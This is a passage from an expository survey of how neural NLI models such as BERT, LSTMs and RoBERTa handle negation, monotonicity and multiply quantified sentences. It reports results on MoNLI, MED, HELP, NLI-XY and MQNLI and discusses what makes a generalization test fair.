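Even the larger training set gave the models very little evidence that negation reverses entailment, so the retraining may count less against them than it seems to. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, found 1,700 training pairs in MultiNLI with "no" or "never" in both sentences, but most of these don't depend on reversed entailment. They counted only 77 downward inferences in the whole training set, including one from "No racin' on the Range" to a hypothesis that bans horse racing there.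 They suggest that such inferences are rare in ordinary text partly because people seldom draw a conclusion that mentions something new unless the context has already made it relevant.

### Testing the rule on withheld words

Geiger and colleagues therefore used a systematic generalization task to give the models suitable evidence. They split the negated pairs so that no replaced word appears in both the training and the test data. The 1,002 training pairs use 27 replaced words, such as "person", "instrument" and "food", and the 200 test pairs use six others. Memorizing labels for the training words therefore doesn't help with the test words. The task is still fair, because the models' scores on the pairs without "not" suggest that they already know, for example, that pugs are dogs, and they can learn from the training pairs what "not" does to other words.

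Fine-tuning a network on a new kind of example can damage what it learned before. To measure this, Geiger and colleagues used *inoculation by fine-tuning*, a method that Liu, Schwartz and Smith introduced in 2019. Researchers fine-tune a trained model on small amounts of challenge data and, for each amount, measure its accuracy on both the challenge set and the original test set. If a small amount fixes the failure without reducing accuracy on the original test set, the cause was probably a gap in the training data. For each amount, Geiger and colleagues tried a range of training settings and reported the version with the best average score on the SNLI and MoNLI test sets, so the figures below may be slightly too high.

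| Model | SNLI before | SNLI after | Negated MoNLI before | Negated MoNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9% | 65.9% | 22.9% | 95.5% |
| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 74.6% | 37.9% | 93.5% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 56.9% | 39.4% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 90.5% | 2.2% | 90.0% |

All four models extended the rule to the withheld words, but only BERT kept its accuracy on SNLI. Every fine-tuning pair contained "not", so a model could pass the test by reversing the relation between the words in every sentence, negated or not. Such a model would make many mistakes on SNLI, where negation is rare. ESIM may have done this, since its SNLI accuracy fell to 56.9%, but BERT probably did not, since it lost only 0.3 percentage points.

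CBOW outscored BERT on the negated pairs, even though it can't represent which word "not" applies to. Detecting "not" is enough in MoNLI because, whenever it is present, it applies to the noun that changes. The range of test words is also narrow, since 152 of the 200 test pairs are built around "dog" or "building".

Further runs showed that the models' knowledge of word relations came from pretraining. ESIM normally starts from GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from large amounts of text. Without SNLI training, ESIM with GloVe scored 98.0% on the negated test pairs, and BERT with its usual pretraining scored 96.7%. Without any pretraining, ESIM fell to 35.5% and BERT to 62.3%. The drop makes sense because the fine-tuning pairs contain no information about how the withheld words are related. BERT's 62.3% is still above chance, which Geiger and colleagues take as a sign that MoNLI has some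 statistical cues of its own.

They conclude that the models probably compute the relation between the two words, but they call this evidence weak because passing such a test doesn't guarantee any particular internal structure. So they then probed BERT's internal vectors and swapped vectors between inputs.

### Other words that reverse entailment

English has many words besides "not" that reverse entailment, including "few", "without", "hardly", "deny" and "if". Yanaka and colleagues built the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED) to cover a wider range of them. Each of its 5,382 pairs is labelled entailment or non-entailment. About three quarters of the pairs come from crowdworkers, and most of the rest are examples from linguistics publications.

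For the crowdsourced part, software parsed ordinary sentences and marked phrases in upward or downward positions. Workers then replaced the marked phrase with something more specific, for instance changing "music" to "rock 'n' roll" in "Tom hardly ever listens to music". The position determines the label, which is entailment for downward positions and non-entailment for upward ones. Three other workers judged each of the 15,339 resulting pairs and could also reject it as unnatural. All three agreed with the computed label on only 3,354 pairs. Yanaka and colleagues kept these and added reversed versions where the logic allowed it.

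The paper counts 1,820 upward, 3,270 downward and 292 non-monotone pairs. In non-monotone pairs, such as those with "exactly one", substituting neither a more general nor a more specific term is guaranteed to keep the sentence true. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) reports that the released file has two more downward pairs and two fewer upward ones.

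BERT trained on MultiNLI got 82.7% of MED's upward pairs right and 22.8% of its downward pairs. Four of five models trained on SNLI also did better on upward pairs. KIM, a version of ESIM given word relations from WordNet, scored 78.8% on upward pairs and 30.3% on downward pairs, compared with 71.1% and 45.2% for plain ESIM. KIM thus did worse than ESIM where the context reverses entailment, as one would expect if it applies those word relations regardless of context.

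To find out whether more data would help, the same group automatically generated a training set called *HELP* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019). The method starts from sentences with hand-checked grammatical annotations. A program finds a word such as "every" or "no", works out the direction of entailment in the phrases it affects, and then either replaces a word with a WordNet hypernym or hyponym or deletes a modifier. HELP has about 36,000 pairs, 21,192 of them downward inferences. In a sample of 500 pairs, 146 were unnatural, including one with the sentence "You have no driving happening".

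Adding HELP to MultiNLI raised BERT's accuracy on MED's downward pairs from 22.8% to 70.3% and lowered its accuracy on upward pairs from 82.7% to 76.0%. Its MultiNLI score barely changed (84.6% to 84.4% on the matched set). Yanaka and colleagues also measured the correlation between BERT's answers and the correct ones on the 30 downward problems in the GLUE diagnostic set, where 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete reversal. Adding HELP raised the correlation from −0.675 to 0.298, while adding 500,000 artificial sentences with several quantifiers, many times the size of HELP, raised it only to −0.493. So the amount of data mattered less than whether it combined word relations with the words that reverse them.

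BERT probably did not learn the general rule from HELP. When Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on upward examples alone, it became more accurate on upward pairs and less accurate on downward pairs. Training on downward examples alone had the opposite effect. In mixed training sets of 5,000 examples, BERT did better on whichever direction made up more than half of the data. A model that determined the direction from each sentence should not get worse at one direction while learning the other.

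MED also has 240 pairs in which two reversals cancel, as in "Every cook who is not a tall man ran", which entails "Every cook who is not a man ran". BERT got 74.2% of these right before it was trained on HELP and only 28.7% afterwards. A model can get these pairs right by ignoring both reversals, but will get them wrong if it reverses only once. The drop suggests that BERT had learned to reverse entailment when it meets words like "not" and "every", but not to count the reversals.

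Missing data doesn't easily explain some failures. HELP contains about 21,000 pairs in which the hypothesis either reuses the premise's words without following from it or adds words and still follows. Models trained on HELP still missed many pairs of this kind. For instance, they accepted that someone in either London or Paris is in London. Yanaka and colleagues also took downward pairs that every model had got wrong and replaced "few" with "a few" or deleted it. BERT gave the same answers as before, even though "few" reverses entailment and "a few" doesn't.

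### New combinations and new sentence structures

MoNLI withholds words from training but keeps the kind of sentence the same. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, also varied the structure. They generated sentences from a small grammar with four upward quantifiers ("some", "a few", "at least three", "more than three") and four downward ones ("no", "few", "less than three", "at most three"). They then created the hypotheses with seven kinds of change, such as replacing "dogs" with "animals" or deleting an adjective. A theorem prover confirmed the labels, and half of the pairs were entailments. They tested BERT, an ordinary recurrent network (LSTM) and a version of the LSTM that follows each sentence's grammatical tree (TreeLSTM).

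In the first experiment, the training data contained one quantifier with every kind of change, and every quantifier with one kind of change. The test used the remaining combinations. For example, a model might be trained on "some" with deleted adjectives and "several" with "dogs" changed to "animals", then tested on "several" with a deleted adjective. BERT scored about 75% and the other two models scored close to chance. After training on every kind of change for one more upward and one more downward quantifier, BERT scored 100%.

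Accuracy then fell significantly when the test sentences began with an adverb, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", and fell further when they began with a phrase such as "Near the shore". The added words do not affect the label, and the models had seen them in training. In Hadley's terms, BERT handled new combinations of words in familiar positions but failed when a word moved to a new position. Yanaka and colleagues suspect that the models relied mostly on the beginnings of the sentences in each pair. The grammar makes this shortcut workable because most training sentences in this experiment open with a quantifier, and each of the eight quantifiers has the same direction of monotonicity for its noun and its verb phrase.

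A further experiment tested longer sentences. At depth 1 a sentence has no embedded clause, as in "Some dogs ran". At depth 2 it has one, as in "Some animals which chased some dogs ran", and each further level adds another clause with its own quantifier. The models trained on depths 1 and 2:

| Depth of test sentences | BERT | LSTM | TreeLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
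| 2 (in training) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 75.4% | 86.4% |
| 4 | 55.0% | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 45.8% | 48.4% |

After training on depths 1 and 2, all three models generalized to depth 3 to some degree. BERT's accuracy at that depth varied by about 10 percentage points between training runs, while TreeLSTM's varied by about 4. At depth 5, all were at or near chance. Adding depth 3 to the training data brought BERT to 77.9% at depth 4 but only 53.5% at depth 5, so its limit was still about one level beyond the training data. Adding MultiNLI to the training data for depths 1 and 2 lowered BERT's accuracy at depth 3 from 75.2% to 67.8%.

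The models also failed to generalize from long sentences to shorter ones. BERT trained only on depth 3 scored 100% there, but 49.6% at depth 1 and 49.8% at depth 2. If it had judged the long sentences by combining judgments about their parts, it should have been able to judge those parts on their own. The training data did not favor this method, since one that works only for long sentences fits the data equally well. The depth-1 test still rules out unfamiliar words and added complexity as explanations for the failure.

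### Changing one part of the input at a time

Accuracy reflects both how well a model responds to changes that matter and how well it ignores changes that don't. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, measured these two abilities separately. They used NLI-XY, a dataset assembled from parts of MED. In each NLI-XY example, the premise and hypothesis share a context and differ only in the term that fills one slot. For instance, "I do not have any ___" could be completed with "sugar" in the premise and "brown sugar" in the hypothesis. The correct label depends only on the monotonicity of the context and the relation between the two terms.

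They kept one of these parts fixed and replaced the other, which gives four kinds of intervention on the input:

- a new context with the opposite monotonicity, which should change the answer (14,270 cases);
- a new context with the same monotonicity, which should not (20,910);
- a new word pair with a different relation, which should change the answer (22,640);
- a new word pair with the same relation, which should not (25,960).

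For instance, changing "There are no students yet" and "There are no first-year students yet" to sentences about people and women leaves the label as entailment. In the expanded version of the study, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, define the effect of a set of interventions *I* as the share that change the model's prediction:

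effect(*I*) = (1/|*I*|) · Σ CP(*n*, *n*′),

where *n* is the original example, *n*′ is the changed one, and CP is 1 if the model gives them different labels and 0 otherwise. The ideal value is 1 when the correct label changes and 0 when it doesn't. The first quantity measures sensitivity, and a low value of the second means robustness.

The table gives these effects for word pairs, as percentages. For contexts, it gives the category Rozanova and colleagues assigned to each model's sensitivity relative to the other models. The MultiNLI scores use two labels, with neutral and contradiction merged. BART and InfoBERT are Transformers, like BERT and RoBERTa.

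| Model and training data | MultiNLI, matched | Prediction changes when word relation changes | Prediction changes when relation stays the same | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 62.0% | 35.0% | 34.1% | mid |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 94.1% | 61.3% | 34.3% | lowest |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI then HELP | 66.8% | 75.4% | 27.6% | highest |
| BART, MultiNLI | 94.0% | 61.8% | 34.2% | low |
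| BART, MultiNLI then HELP | 80.2% | 76.6% | 26.8% | highest |
| RoBERTa, four NLI datasets | 93.6% | 68.2% | 29.4% | lowest |
| InfoBERT, three NLI datasets | 94.3% | 67.4% | 29.1% | low |

The models with the best benchmark scores respond to the words but hardly to the context. RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI has the lowest sensitivity to context and the highest robustness. This robustness does not show better reasoning, because a model that ignores the context never changes its answer when the context changes. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa answers "entailment" whenever the word in the premise is the more specific one. BERT, a weaker model, seems to have made the same mistake on MoNLI, which has far fewer contexts.

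Training on HELP improved both RoBERTa and BART. Training RoBERTa on four general NLI datasets did not make it more sensitive to context, so the benefit of HELP isn't just due to more data. HELP also improved how the models handled word pairs, whereas earlier work had found only that it improved their treatment of context. But RoBERTa's score on MultiNLI fell by 27 percentage points after training on HELP, while BERT's had barely fallen in the original HELP experiments. A likely reason is that BERT was trained on the two datasets together, while RoBERTa was trained on HELP in a separate round of fine-tuning, which makes forgetting easier.

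Some of these results should be read with caution. BERT's predictions changed about equally often whether or not they should have, but its apparent failure to use word relations at all may be particular to this copy of the model, which scored only 76.6% on SNLI with two labels. The copy that Geiger and colleagues trained scored 90.8% with three. Rozanova and colleagues warn that published models number their labels differently and that they may have misread some labels. Exchanging contexts also produces odd sentences, such as "All strawberries study English", and a model may react to the oddness. When a prediction does change, the model could be responding to the monotonicity of the new context or to particular words in it. Comparing the effects of relevant and irrelevant changes gives some indication of which, but changing the text alone can't settle the question.

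### Large language models and negation

Large language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, which is called *in-context learning*. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested whether two such models could learn this way to find the negation word in a sentence and its *scope*, the part of the sentence that it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". They tested these two abilities, which understanding negation requires, rather than asking the models for entailment labels.

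The 1,078 test sentences came from a collection of reviews in which people had marked negations and their scope. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and no instructions, and the test sentences combined words in ways that the examples did not. The models had to give the scope in one of four formats. Yanaka and Yamamoto argue that a model with a systematic grasp of scope should succeed in any of them. For comparison, they scored trivial strategies: always naming "not" as the negation word, taking everything from the negation word onward as the scope, or giving the sentence's last word as the end of the scope.

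| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Trivial strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mark each token 1 (in scope) or 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

Neither model did better at finding the negation word than the strategy of always answering "not". Only Qwen3-4B clearly beat the trivial strategy for scope, and only in two formats. This model copied out the scope correctly in 76.0% of cases but never marked it correctly with ones and zeros, so the format must account for part of the failure. Without instructions, a model has to work out from ten examples what the digits mean and then produce exactly one digit per token. As with the COGS benchmark, a low score can result from the required answer format.

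Yanaka and Yamamoto then looked for an internal representation of each task that would carry over to new sentences, using two kinds of vector. A *function vector* summarizes the outputs of the ten attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that contribute most to performing the task. They computed it from prompts with solved examples and added it to the model's internal state on a prompt without any. A *task vector* is the whole internal state at the last position of a prompt with examples. They substituted it for the corresponding state in a prompt without them. If the model then performs the task, the vector must have carried usable information about what to do.

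They tried this only on sentences that the model had answered correctly when given ten examples. For finding the negation word, the best vectors restored about 90% of GPT-J-6B's correct answers and 80% of Qwen3-4B's. For finding the scope, the figure ranged from 0% to 50%, and task vectors generally worked better than function vectors. The success with negation words may be less impressive than it looks, because "not" is the right answer for nearly two thirds of the test sentences. A vector that merely made the model output "not" would also restore many correct answers.

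GPT-J-6B dates from 2021, and both models are very small by the standards of 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of what the largest models can do. The test sentences may also have been in the two models' pretraining data. Yanaka and Yamamoto therefore use a looser definition of systematicity, which requires only that the examples in the prompt not contain the word combinations in the test sentences. They propose extending the method to monotonicity, where a model would have to use the scope of a negation to determine the direction of entailment.

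## Generalization tests with several quantifiers

A model may fail a generalization test because of its own limitations or because of its training data. On MoNLI, BERT got the negated pairs wrong until it trained on suitable examples, so the failure was mostly due to the data. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) set out to rule out inadequate training data in advance. They defined what it means for training data to contain enough information, built a dataset that satisfies the definition, and tested which networks still failed. The dataset, now known as Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), consists of sentences with two quantifiers, such as "every" and "some".

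### A definition of fairness

The definition covers problems we can solve by combining parts step by step. To work out (2 + 3) × 4, we first add 2 and 3 and then multiply the result by 4. The second step needs the number 5 but not the fact that it came from 2 and 3. A *composition tree* describes such a procedure, with the inputs at the leaves. Every higher node has a set of possible values and a function that computes its value from the nodes directly below it. The value at the top is the answer.

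Geiger and colleagues then describe a very simple learner. It receives the shape of the tree and, for each training example, the correct value at every node. For each node, it keeps a table of the value that goes with each combination of values at the nodes below. Given a new example, it works up the tree, looking up each node's value in that node's table. The learner only memorizes, but because it memorizes single steps rather than whole examples, it can handle any new example made of familiar steps.

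Training data are *fair* for a task if this learner masters the task perfectly from them. It does so whenever the data include every combination of inputs that each node's function can receive. If a network fails after training on fair data, missing information cannot be the reason, because this learner, a trivial program, mastered the task from the same data.

The paper illustrates this with eight sentences of propositional logic. Each has a truth value (T or F), then ⇒ ("if … then"), then either ¬ ("not") or ε, which does nothing, and then another truth value. A sentence with ⇒ is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. Four of the eight sentences are enough for training:

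| Training sentence | Value of the right side | Value of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | F | F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F | T |
| F ⇒ εT | T | T |

These sentences show ¬ and ε with both truth values and ⇒ with all four combinations of left and right values, so the learner can evaluate the other four sentences. To evaluate T ⇒ ¬T, which it has never seen, it looks up ¬T and finds F, then looks up T ⇒ F and finds F.

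Fairness guarantees that a solution exists, but not that the intended rule is the only one that fits the training data. In the table, a training sentence is false exactly when it starts with T and contains ε. A network that learned this pattern would label all four training sentences correctly but mislabel two of the four test sentences (T ⇒ ¬T and T ⇒ εT). The simple learner avoids this mistake because it is given the tree. A network that fails a fair test may therefore be able to represent the right procedure but have learned a different one.

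### Seven relations and joint projectivity

In NLI, the values at the nodes are relations between a phrase in the premise and the matching phrase in the hypothesis. Entailment and its reverse were enough to explain MoNLI, but combinations of quantifiers and negations produce other relations. Geiger and colleagues use the seven relations of a natural logic that Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning published in 2009. In the table, *x* and *y* are the sets of things that two expressions describe, and *U* is the set of everything.

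| Relation | Symbol | Example | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | ≡ | couch, sofa | *x* = *y* |
| Entailment | ⊏ | crow, bird | *x* ⊂ *y* |
| Reverse entailment | ⊐ | bird, crow | *x* ⊃ *y* |
| Negation | ^ | human, nonhuman | *x* ∩ *y* = ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* = *U* |
| Alternation | ∣ | cat, dog | *x* ∩ *y* = ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* ≠ *U* |
| Cover | ⌣ | animal, nonhuman | *x* ∩ *y* ≠ ∅ and *x* ∪ *y* = *U* |
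| Independence | # | hungry, hippo | all other cases |

Between whole sentences, equivalence and entailment correspond to the NLI label "entailment", and negation and alternation correspond to "contradiction". The other three mean "neutral".

Words such as "not" and "every" turn one relation into another. A word's *projectivity signature* lists what the word does to each of the seven relations. MoNLI tests one entry in the signature of "not", the rule that negation turns entailment into reverse entailment.

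This works as long as both sentences contain the same logical word, but a premise with "every" may go with a hypothesis with "some". Geiger and colleagues therefore added *joint projectivity signatures*, which cover pairs of words. If phrases X and Y stand in relation R, the joint signature P of the words f and g gives the relation between f(X) and g(Y):

relation between f(X) and g(Y) = P_{f/g}(R)

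When the premise has "every animal" and the hypothesis has "some dog", the nouns stand in reverse entailment, because "animal" is more general than "dog". The signature for every/some turns this into entailment. If every animal is asleep, then some dog is asleep, assuming that there are dogs. When the premise has "some animal" and the hypothesis has "every dog", the nouns are still in reverse entailment, but the signature for some/every preserves that relation. If every dog is asleep, then some animal is asleep, but one sleeping animal doesn't mean that every dog is asleep.

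Without joint signatures, the 2009 system misses some inferences. For example, it treats "some dog eats" and "every dog does not eat" as independent. If the second sentence means that no dog eats, exactly one of the two sentences must be true, so the correct relation is negation.

### Why some earlier tests were unfair

A fair NLI dataset must include training examples of each pair of quantifiers acting on every relation it can act on. Geiger and colleagues argue that two earlier studies broke this rule. Both used a dataset that Samuel Bowman built in 2013, with one quantifier in each sentence. In one of his own tests, Bowman withheld all examples with a certain pair of quantifiers from training, for instance "all" in the premise and "some" in the hypothesis. In another, he withheld only the examples in which a certain pair acted on a certain relation. In both cases, the simple learner's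 table lacks an entry needed for the test.

In 2018, Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema withheld from training the examples that depend on De Morgan's laws for quantifiers, by which "not all dogs bark" is equivalent to "some dogs do not bark". They concluded that their networks had not found the general solution one would expect from a model that had learned natural logic. But the withheld examples were the only ones in the dataset that showed how the pairs all/no and not all/some act on equivalence and negation, so by the fairness standard, the training data did not determine the right answers.

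The 2020 experiment by Yanaka and colleagues, which withheld combinations of quantifiers and word changes, does better on this point. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) gives an example of such a split. A model trains on "No animals run", which entails "No dogs run", and on "Some small dogs run", which entails "Some dogs run". It is tested on whether "No dogs run" entails "No small dogs run". A learner that first reduces each change to a relation has already seen "no" applied to reverse entailment, in the change from "animals" to "dogs".

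Whether a test is fair depends on the tree, though. Geiger and colleagues derive most of their joint signatures from a few others by treating "no" as "not some". A learner that did the same could fill in a missing pair of quantifiers and pass one of the "unfair" tests. It would be impressive if a model passed such a test, though we would learn little about a model that failed.

The standard also rules out tests of what Hadley called strong systematicity. The simple learner has a separate table for each node, so a noun that appeared only as an object in training is new to it as a subject. By this standard, the test that Hadley's child passes at the zoo would be unfair. A perfect score on a fair test therefore shows only weak systematicity. Geiger and colleagues' splits are still much harder than Hadley's definition of weak systematicity requires, because they deliberately withhold combinations.

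### How MQNLI is built

Every MQNLI sentence has the same nine positions. In this example, the premise entails the hypothesis:

| Position | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Subject quantifier | every | no |
| Subject adjective | tall | tall |
| Subject noun | kid | kid |
| Negation | ε | does not |
| Adverb | happily | ε |
| Verb | kicks | kicks |
| Object quantifier | every | some |
| Object adjective | ε | large |
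| Object noun | rock | rock |

The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no", and each of the other categories except negation has 100 words. The symbol ε is a meaningless padding token that fills the place of a missing adjective, adverb or negation so that matching words always line up. Verbs don't change form, hence "does not kicks". Quantifiers and negations apply in the order they appear, so the hypothesis means that there is no tall kid who fails to kick some large rock.

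The composition tree works out the label from the bottom:

1. "Rock" and "large rock" stand in reverse entailment, and "happily kicks" entails "kicks".
2. The signature for every/some combines these, so "happily kicks every rock" entails "kicks some large rock".
3. The hypothesis negates its verb phrase. Nobody can both happily kick every rock and fail to kick some large rock, so the relation becomes alternation.
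4. The subjects are the same, and the signature for every/no turns alternation between the verb phrases into entailment between the sentences.

Two different words in the same position are always independent, so "kid" and "baker" neither entail nor exclude each other. A model therefore needs no facts about word meanings, such as that elms are trees. It only has to detect whether two words are the same and whether a modifier is present, and the remaining difficulty comes from combining quantifiers, modifiers and negation. To get the labels, Geiger and colleagues translated each pair into first-order logic and ran an automatic theorem prover, assuming that every expression applies to at least one thing but not to everything.

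About 98% of randomly generated pairs are neutral, so they sampled the data to make the three labels equally common. They also balanced the relations between matching adjective-noun phrases, so that equivalence, entailment, reverse entailment and independence were equally common. Without this step, more than 99% of these phrase pairs would have been independent.

A model can still use one shortcut, which is to count the negations and negative quantifiers ("no" and "not every") in the two sentences together. The total is always even when the premise entails the hypothesis and always odd when the two contradict each other. Geiger and colleagues mention this as a reason why contradictions are easy to tell from entailments. A program that answered "entailment" for even totals and "contradiction" for odd ones, and never "neutral", would score about 67% on a balanced test set. That is a more useful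 baseline than the 33% expected from random guessing.

The tree allows more than 10²⁶ different examples, of which the training set contains 500,000. A setting in the data-generating program controls how much the training set overlaps with the test set. At the easiest setting, the training data can come from the whole space of examples, and a model can succeed by memorizing. At the hardest setting, the training data contain only the minimum that fairness requires, as in the four logic sentences above. There, a true right side always appears as ¬F when the left side is T and as εT when the left side is F, and the test sentences reverse this arrangement.

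The simple learner is given the correct value at every node, so a fair comparison has to give the networks this information too. Geiger and colleagues trained them to make 12 predictions for each example: the label of the full sentence pair and the relations between 11 pairs of matching words and phrases, such as "happily kicks every rock" and "kicks some large rock". They also ran the simple learner on the data and confirmed that it learned a perfect solution.

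### Results on random and hard splits

An earlier paper by the same group, *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2018), used the same kind of sentences with an ordinary random split, and most networks scored about 96%. The 2019 paper moved to the fair splits, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) added results for BERT and a BiLSTM on the hardest one.

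Four of the networks from 2018 and 2019 were standard designs: CBOW, an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, and TreeNN. Attention lets the LSTM also compare individual words in the two sentences, and TreeNN combines the words of each sentence along its grammatical tree. The other two, CompTreeNN and CompTreeNTN, were designed for this task. Both process premise and hypothesis together in a single tree with the same shape as the composition tree, but CompTreeNTN uses a more powerful function to combine vectors.

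| Model | Random split, test | Hardest fair split, training | Hardest fair split, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 69.7% | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| TreeNN | 96.0% | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| LSTM | 95.6% | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 95.8% | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| CompTreeNN | 99.9% | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | – | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| BiLSTM (2021) | – | 99.4% | 46.3% |
| BERT (2021) | – | 100.0% | 88.5% |

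Despite scores of 96% on the random split, the standard networks other than CBOW made a consistent mistake. They had learned the quantifiers, the negation and whether each modifier was present, but they largely ignored which nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs the sentences contained. For example, they judged that "Every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" entails "Every wild baker sells some rock". That would be correct if "Swiss" and "wild" were the same word, and "rubs" and "sells" were too. On the pairs that are neutral only because of such word differences, the LSTM scored 26.9% and TreeNN 31.1%, compared with 98.1% for CompTreeNN. These pairs were too rare to affect the overall score much.

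On the hardest fair split, all the standard networks from 2019 scored between 47% and 54%, lower than the counting program would have scored. The LSTM got 98.4% of its training examples right but only 52.5% of the test examples, so it had evidently learned patterns that hold only in the training set. When Geiger and colleagues made the training data more redundant, CompTreeNN and CompTreeNTN quickly reached perfect scores. The standard networks didn't improve much until the task had become almost pure memorization, and CBOW didn't improve much even then because it can't represent word order.

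The averages cover five runs, and the results for CompTreeNN and TreeNN vary considerably between runs, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±8 percentage points. One TreeNN run reached 65.8%, which suggests that this design can do better than its average indicates.

Every network failed the hardest split when trained without phrase labels. Geiger and colleagues expected this, because the task is not fair by their definition without those labels.

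### Was the architecture to blame?

In sections called "The Problem is Architecture", the 2018 and 2019 papers both argue that CBOW, TreeNN and the LSTM compress sentences too early. Natural logic compares premise and hypothesis phrase by phrase, starting with the smallest phrases. These models instead reduce each sentence to a vector of 100 numbers before comparing the two, which loses much of the detail the comparison needs. The errors on the random split support this argument. When the LSTM responded to a changed word, the word was usually in the object, at the end of the sentence, while TreeNN usually responded to changes in the subject. In both models, these were the last words added to the sentence vector. The LSTM with attention can compare words directly, but it can't then compare the phrases built from those words, or the larger phrases built from those.

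Geiger and colleagues tested other explanations. Vectors of 200 numbers gave almost the same results as vectors of 100, so the networks were not simply too small. In 2018, they also searched a wide range of training settings for the LSTM. The runs fell into two groups, one that made the mistake described above throughout and one that partly overcame it, but no setting solved the problem. They concluded in the 2018 paper that these models cannot learn the task.

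That is a strong conclusion to draw from a search over a limited set of options. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) greatly improved Transformers that had failed other systematic generalization tests by making basic changes, such as to how a model represents the positions of words and when training stops. Accuracy on COGS, a benchmark that turns sentences into logical formulas, rose from 35% to 81%. The differences hardly showed on randomly split data, so researchers who choose settings on such data would miss the better ones. Geiger and colleagues avoided this mistake in 2019 by choosing settings on withheld combinations. But they gave each setting only three passes through the training data, which may favor settings that learn quickly over those that end up better.

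BERT's 88.5% is evidence against the broad version of the claim. In 2019, the only networks that did well had built-in information about how the two sentences align and the shape of the tree. BERT is a general-purpose model with neither built in, yet it beat CompTreeNN, which the 2021 paper treats as an idealized upper bound for the task. It scored below CompTreeNTN's 90.3%, which that paper's comparison leaves out.

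BERT's result fits well with the narrower claim that compressing the sentences separately causes the failure. BERT processes both sentences as one sequence, so its layers can compare words across them, and later layers can compare the results of earlier comparisons, which the LSTM with attention could not do. But the BiLSTM also processed both sentences as one sequence and scored only 46.3%, so processing them together is evidently not enough to prevent the failure.

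BERT also had the advantage of starting from pretrained weights. The networks of 2018 and 2019 started from random word vectors and took artificial tokens as input, with "not every" as a single symbol. For the 2021 experiments, the researchers used English words and split "not every" and "does not" into separate tokens so that BERT could use what it had learned about them in pretraining. The BiLSTM received the same tokens but started from random weights. The comparison therefore changes both the architecture and the pretraining. To separate their effects, one could train a Transformer on MQNLI from random weights, or pretrain an LSTM on English first.

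There are reasons to doubt that pretraining alone explains BERT's 88.5% on the hardest MQNLI split. BERT had the same pretraining when it ignored "not" in MoNLI, so pretraining didn't lead it to use negation correctly there. And without the labels for phrases, its score on the MQNLI split fell to 54.5%, about what the standard networks of 2019 scored with those labels. BERT's architecture and pretraining weren't enough to produce the general solution from whole sentences alone. It also needed supervision on the intermediate steps, which ordinary NLI data don't provide.

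A high score on withheld combinations suggests that BERT computes something like the relations in the tree, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* tests this by swapping BERT's internal states. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) later used MQNLI as one of the tasks in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, where they tried training a network to follow a chosen causal model.

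### What the artificial language leaves out

The artificial language makes the results easier to interpret. Nobody can dispute the labels, crowdworkers' habits don't bias the data, and the researchers know exactly which combinations a network saw, unless it was pretrained. But all MQNLI sentences have the same structure, with no embedded clauses, so the dataset can't test whether a model that handles short sentences also handles longer ones. The models in Yanaka and colleagues' 2020 experiments failed at this. A network could also learn a separate procedure for each of the nine positions and still label every example correctly.

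MQNLI applies quantifiers in the order they appear, which removes an ambiguity common in English. "A child climbed every tree" can mean that one child climbed them all, or that each tree had some child who climbed it. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025), which compares how people and language models read such sentences in English and Chinese, cites evidence that readings that follow the order of the quantifiers are easier to process and that children acquire them earlier. MQNLI thus uses the easier reading. But many English speakers would take "every dog does not eat" to mean that not all dogs eat. MQNLI counts only the reading on which no dogs eat, so a model pretrained on English may have to unlearn the other one.

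Four quantifiers are also a small sample of those in English. In *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022) built GQNLI, a test of 300 pairs in ordinary English with one to three quantifiers per sentence, including "most", "fewer than" a given number, fractions and percentages. The best model they tested, a version of the Transformer DeBERTa trained on several NLI datasets, got 48% right. Another version correctly identified a contradiction between two thirds of six children wearing red tops and "Between 80% and 90% children do not wear red tops". It got the same problem wrong when the problem's colors were changed from red and green to beige and cyan.

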